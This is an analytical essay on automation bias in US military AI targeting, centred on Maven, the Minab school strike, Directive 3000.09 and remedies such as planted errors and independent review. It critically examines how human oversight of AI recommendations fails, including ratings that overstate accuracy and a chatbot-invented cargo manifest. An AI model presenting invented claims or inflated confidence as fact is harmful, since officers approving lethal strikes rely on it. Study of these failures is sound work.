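Shabibi also describes how people acted on Maven's output in a single attack. In 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim, then opened a second review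 and never released the results.

Maven correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the commander made the fatal mistake when he judged that the people inside were a threat. The alert may still have influenced him. Most of the surveillance was aimed at the compound, and in the middle of a raid he could easily have taken a sudden alert about an unnoticed vehicle as a warning of danger, although the software had detected only a vehicle. To find out, investigators would need to know what the alert looked like on his screen and what else he knew about the vehicle when he ordered the attack.

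## Can human review and training correct the bias?

Review and training can reduce automation bias, but reviewers need time to check the software's advice and evidence that didn't come from that software. The usual safeguard, requiring a person to approve each strike, guarantees neither. In experiments, people resisted wrong advice better after they had seen the adviser fail or had learned promptly that the advice was wrong. Headquarters at war often can't give their staff that feedback.

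### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define an appropriate level or require a person to approve every shot. A Patriot battery in automatic mode can therefore comply if people set its limits and can stop it.

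Officials often make the policy sound stricter than it is. Hill and Gerras (2024) quote Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, who said in 2023, "There is always a human responsible for the use of force." That is true even when a commander switches on automatic mode and never sees the target, because he is still responsible for what it does.

The directive also requires realistic testing, trained operators and controls that show them clearly what the weapon is doing. Most new weapons that would choose and attack targets on their own need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Exceptions include some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks.

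These rules barely apply to software that only recommends targets. The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. Suppose a program proposes a farmyard, an officer approves it after 14 seconds, and a guided missile flies to the coordinates. The missile counts as semi-autonomous because an operator selected the target, however little he knew about it. If engineers moved the same program into the missile and let it choose the target, the weapon would need senior approval. Extending the directive to recommendation software would subject that software to its rules on testing and training, but an officer could still approve a target without checking it.

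### Why approval may fail at machine speed

Hill and Gerras argue that human approval will break down in high-intensity war, even if people have abilities that machines lack. The Pentagon expects people and AI together to outperform either alone. Hill and Gerras reply that the quality of a decision also depends on the conditions in which someone makes it, and that a fast kill chain creates conditions that suit people very badly.

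Hill and Gerras expect trouble once decisions are needed faster than the staff can make them. More sensors, large numbers of unmanned weapons and closer links between units will make decisions faster and more complicated. Suppose software proposes 60 targets an hour and an officer needs two minutes to review each. He can clear only 30 an hour, so after an eight-hour shift 240 are waiting, and the last of them will wait another eight hours. By then a launcher will have moved. They warn that these delays compound, because each late decision makes the next one more out of date.

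The officer can ask for help, give up or improvise. Help will be scarce if everyone is overloaded, and military culture discourages giving up, so Hill and Gerras expect him to improvise. He may bundle his approvals, for example by accepting a package of ten strikes instead of judging each one. He would then only be supervising, although officially a human would still be in the loop. If each recommendation is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, about 65% of ten-strike packages contain at least one mistake.

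The reviewer may also defer to the machine. Hill and Gerras quote a user of Israel's Lavender program who said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

Or he may change the software's settings without permission, for example by lowering the priority of some decisions, extending their deadlines, asking for shorter summaries or letting the software handle more cases alone. Each change shortens his queue but can disrupt units that rely on the old settings. Hill and Gerras connect this with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small errors grow into large failures because the parts of a complex system depend closely on one another.

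The title *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* refers to an episode of the American comedy *I Love Lucy*. Two workers can't wrap chocolates as fast as the conveyor belt delivers them, so they hide the extra ones in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster. A general who looks only at how quickly his staff clears its queue could make the same mistake.

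Hill and Gerras conclude that partnership between humans and AI "will almost certainly not work" in high-intensity war, though they accept that it will probably work in some other kinds of operation. They also conclude that weapons which kill without human intervention are "probably inevitable".

The essay first appeared on 12 September 2024, well before the war with Iran, so it is a prediction rather than a response to Minab. Some copies show other dates, including 21 December 2024 and 9 September 2026, but War Room, the Army War College's online journal, lists Hill and Gerras under 12 September 2024 in its archive. War Room also dates the whole series to that month in its introduction to *BEYOND INTUITION*, a podcast with Hill, Gerras and Thomas Spahr.

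The prediction is plausible, but the case of Lavender supports it less than Hill and Gerras suggest. They assume that the staff can't slow the pace of decisions. This is true of a crew facing incoming missiles, but Israeli commanders chose how many names to put on the list and reportedly authorised officers to adopt it without examining the intelligence.

Even if review fails, removing the reviewer would not be safe. Removing an officer who approves everything saves time but corrects none of the software's errors. Hill and Gerras suggest that an AI designed to be sensitive to human risk might choose more compassionately than a person using an AI designed only to support decisions. But designers could give the advisory program the same sensitivity and keep the person.

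Hill and Gerras also raise a problem that more time might not solve. They describe research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which people judged job applicants less capable of complex thoughts and emotions when an algorithm rather than a human analyst had selected them. If this carries over to targeting, officers may find it easier to approve killing someone a program has selected. The experiments with Israeli personnel suggest the opposite, because the personnel were less willing to approve the software's strikes.

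### Redesigning review and slowing some decisions

An essay in War on the Rocks accepts that armed forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, but argues that they should redesign it. It proposes that allied governments agree now, before they fully integrate the software, on which judgements humans must continue to make.

British targeting doctrine suggests how to divide the work between software and people. A legal adviser tells the commander whether a strike could comply with international law, and a policy adviser tells the commander whether it should go ahead. No fixed rule can answer the policy adviser's question, because a lawful strike may still divide a coalition or turn a community against the force. Software could help by finding precedents and identifying what allies might object to, but a person would make the judgement.

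The essay's most ambitious proposal is to use AI as a "live red team" that continuously tests each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. This is useful only if the red-team program can find evidence that the targeting software lacks. If both had used the same outdated entry for Minab, the red-team program would probably have supported the recommendation, and staff might have taken that as proof. A program that searched public websites could have found the school.

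*War on the Rocks* acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves, and that software may narrow the options before a commander sees them. It therefore recommends systems that investigators can audit. A review of the mistaken US strike in Kabul in 2021 reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed, which would be impossible if nobody could trace how a program arrived at a target. The redesign would also almost certainly require governments to trust the technology more than they do now. More trust is an awkward remedy for over-trust unless governments also measure how often the critic is wrong.

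A simpler remedy is to slow down the decisions that have no deadline. Of the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran, about 4,000 appeared during the fighting. The other 9,000 or so were presumably less urgent. Checking each of those for ten minutes would have taken 1,500 hours, or about 40 hours a day over 38 days, which is the work of five people on eight-hour shifts. The first day would have needed many more people, but planners could have done most of that day's checks before the war.

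Commanders may want to hit planned targets quickly to keep the enemy off balance, and officers could avoid the delay by marking every target urgent. A headquarters could require officers who mark a target urgent to record when it will be gone and why. A launcher about to drive away would qualify, unlike a building that has stood for ten years.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Several of the experiments on automation bias included a possible remedy. None of them tested it on a working headquarters staff.

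| Remedy | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training about automation bias | Skitka and colleagues' student crews | Fewer wrong instructions followed, but as many unannounced events missed |
| A second crew member | Skitka and colleagues' student crews | No improvement |
| Making people feel accountable | Mosier and colleagues' pilots | No significant effect |
| Seeing the adviser fail beforehand | Tao's nuclear crisis | 9.1% followed its advice to attack, against 31.4% when it had been reliable |
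| Learning the right answer each time | Jones and colleagues' students | An adviser that had always been wrong persuaded 61%, against 89% without feedback |
| Feedback and payment together | Shaw and Nave's puzzles | People rejected 42.3% of wrong answers, against 20.0% |

Seeing an adviser fail seems to work better than a general reminder to be careful. But Tao did not test whether the people who had seen the adviser fail would also reject good advice, so some of the benefit may have come from general distrust. If half the labels in a training exercise are wrong but only one in twenty is wrong in service, graduates may overrule the software far too often. Instructors can reduce this risk by telling students the true error rate and showing them where errors are most common, such as in towns or under cloud.

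Explaining an aid's failures to users without giving them practice may even backfire. In Dzindolet's study, students relied more on an aid once they knew why it sometimes erred, even when they should not have. The West Point cadets' result is weak evidence for classroom teaching, because their knowledge of AI did not explain the result.

Training also did little to reduce omission errors. Exercises could include launchers that the software has not marked. A headquarters could also have someone watch a random sample of the video in which the software found nothing, so that the staff could at least estimate how much it misses.

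### Showing uncertainty and the age of data

People respond to information about reliability, whether or not it is accurate. The cadets gave more weight to an adviser described as fully tested, though it was no more accurate. A confidence rating can therefore do harm. The Air Force program's ratings far exceeded its accuracy, so they would have encouraged the wrong strikes. Ratings should come from tests in similar conditions, and users should be told plainly when no such test exists.

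The age of the evidence is easier to show, because it doesn't depend on a model's estimate of its own reliability. An officer who sees "last image: seven years ago" beside a target has an obvious reason to ask for a new one. But the screen must show when the satellite took the picture, not when somebody last saved the entry, or a clerk who corrects a spelling mistake would make an old image look new. None of the experiments above measured how often such a date would lead officers to check.

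### Recording a human judgement first

An analyst who writes down an opinion before seeing the software's label can't unconsciously copy the label. Answering first also leaves a record of how often the software changes people's minds, and in which direction. Everyone in the aircraft task answered first, so the experiment can't show how much this helps.

Forming an answer before seeing the machine's does not fully protect people. In a study by Jones and colleagues, many students who had been sure of a right answer gave it up after a conversation with a language model, though far fewer did so after reading a single line from it. A headquarters might therefore do better to show analysts a short label than to let them argue with a chatbot, at least until they have examined the sources.

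Judging every target twice would cancel much of the time saved, but judging a sample twice would be practical. If the software proposes 1,000 targets a day, one person could judge a random 50 of them without seeing its labels in a little over eight hours, at ten minutes each. Where the person and the software disagreed, later evidence could show which was right.

### A second analyst

In each of Skitka's crews, both members relied on the same aid. A second analyst is more useful with separate evidence, such as Soviet ground radars provided when Petrov doubted the satellites.

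Adding a second independent reviewer can make final answers less accurate. Suppose two reviewers each catch 40% of the software's errors and wrongly reject 5% of its correct answers, and an objection from either reverses the answer. Together they catch 64% of the errors but wrongly reject almost 10% of the correct answers. The second reviewer raises final accuracy from 73% to about 80% if the software is right 60% of the time, but lowers it from 89.5% to about 87.6% if the software is right 90% of the time. An objection should therefore lead to a closer look rather than an automatic reversal, and headquarters should prioritize second reviewers for the tasks on which the software is least accurate.

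### Labelling AI-written reports

A label could have warned the officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship that the finding about its cargo came from a chatbot. The Israeli experiments suggest that soldiers treat intelligence differently when they know it came from software. However, they might then discount good reports as well as bad ones, and in the aircraft task the public's responses to advice did not differ significantly whether it came from an algorithm or a person.

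An "AI-assisted" label will also lose its meaning if nearly every report carries one. The same label would apply to a report that a model had spell-checked and to one containing a cargo manifest that a model had invented. A more useful label would state which claims came from a model and whether an analyst had read the sources for each one. The officers in Hawaii could then have seen that nobody had checked the key claim.

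### Auditing rejection rates

A headquarters can easily record how often its staff reject the software's recommendations, but that rate means little without the software's error rate. If 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong and officers reject ten, they have caught at most a fifth of the errors. If they reject 50, they may have caught all of the errors or none. Setting a target for rejections would be worse, because officers could meet it by rejecting the easiest recommendations.

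Planted errors give a better measure. In an exercise, the organisers could add 50 targets they know to be wrong. If the staff caught 20, their estimated catch rate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 54%. Repeating the exercise at twice the pace would show how much the catch rate falls when a commander asks for more targets. Nobody should plant errors on a live target list unless a separate check is certain to remove them.

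### Changes to Maven after Minab

The US military has mostly responded to the Minab strike by having software do more checking. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting from September 2026. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also added more public information to its targeting process and strengthened the procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike. Fakti's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175* adds that Palantir's new tools look for gaps that human reviewers missed.

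Some of this addresses what went wrong, since the school had a website and public information could have contradicted the military database. But The Yeshiva World reports that Maven still can't correct the authoritative databases. If an analyst removes a school from one target list, the old entry can return in the next until somebody corrects the source. Similarly, the remarks analysts made in 2019 never reached the main database.

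The new warnings could also encourage omission errors. Officials said some staff had expected Maven to flag old intelligence even though it did not do so reliably. Now that Maven is meant to flag it, officers have more reason to assume that an entry without a warning is safe.

Maven could still reduce errors even if staff stop checking the entries it doesn't flag. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets includes 20 outdated entries, and staff without the new tools would find ten of them, leaving ten. If Maven flags 16 and staff stop checking the rest, only four remain. If it flags only eight, 12 remain, more than without the tools. Neither account gives Maven's actual detection rate, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer. In Vals's tests, language models often mistook the Minab school for a military site even in recent images, which is a reason for caution.

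### Cuts to the people who check

Before the military added checks to Maven, it had lost many of the people who might have checked independently. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) summarises a May 2026 report by the Pentagon's inspector general on a 2022 plan to track, investigate and reduce civilian harm. The department had asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal the law that requires its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Meetings had stopped, staff had left or moved to other work, and some funding had ended, although nobody had formally decided the programme's future. The inspector general warned that the department might not be complying with its own civilian harm policy, which federal law requires it to have.

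Al Jazeera reports that the inspector general found that none of the plan's 11 main objectives had been fully met by the end of 2025, when the whole plan was due to be in effect. Dan Driscoll, the Army secretary, told the House Armed Services Committee that some of the disruption came from reorganisation and that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that it seemed the programme was "being gutted".

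The protection centre shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, a summary of an investigation by The Intercept. Service members now use Maven and another program, AskSage, to assess the civilian surroundings of possible targets. The original investigation, *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026), adds that the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

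A defence official claimed that Maven gives civilians a "better layer of protection", according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*. This could be true of some tasks, since software can search far more records than nine people can. But if Maven both proposes a target and assesses the civilians around it, one gap in its data can cause errors in both. The official did not compare the errors that Maven and the former staff each caught, which would be necessary to support the claim.

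The cuts also weaken feedback, one of the few remedies with a measured benefit. The Pentagon stopped developing a database of incidents in which US actions harmed civilians. Truthout reports that when Airwars tried to submit evidence of civilian casualties to Southern Command, which runs US operations in Latin America, the command replied that it had no system for handling such reports. An officer there may never learn that he approved a strike on the wrong people, and nobody can use his mistake to train other officers.

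Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, reported in August that criticism of the cuts might lead the Pentagon to partly reverse them. Restored staff would be a stronger safeguard if they could see targets before a strike, since no rule required them to review the school in Minab.

### What Congress has asked

In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified the target's accuracy. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), which reported their letter, also says Maven drafts a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer who starts from that draft may read the software's argument for an attack before seeing the evidence against it.

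On September 16, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning fits the experiments, in which people often approved wrong answers they could have checked. If the Pentagon tells the House Democrats that a person verified the target in Minab, they will still need to know which image that person used, how old it was and how much time there was to check it.
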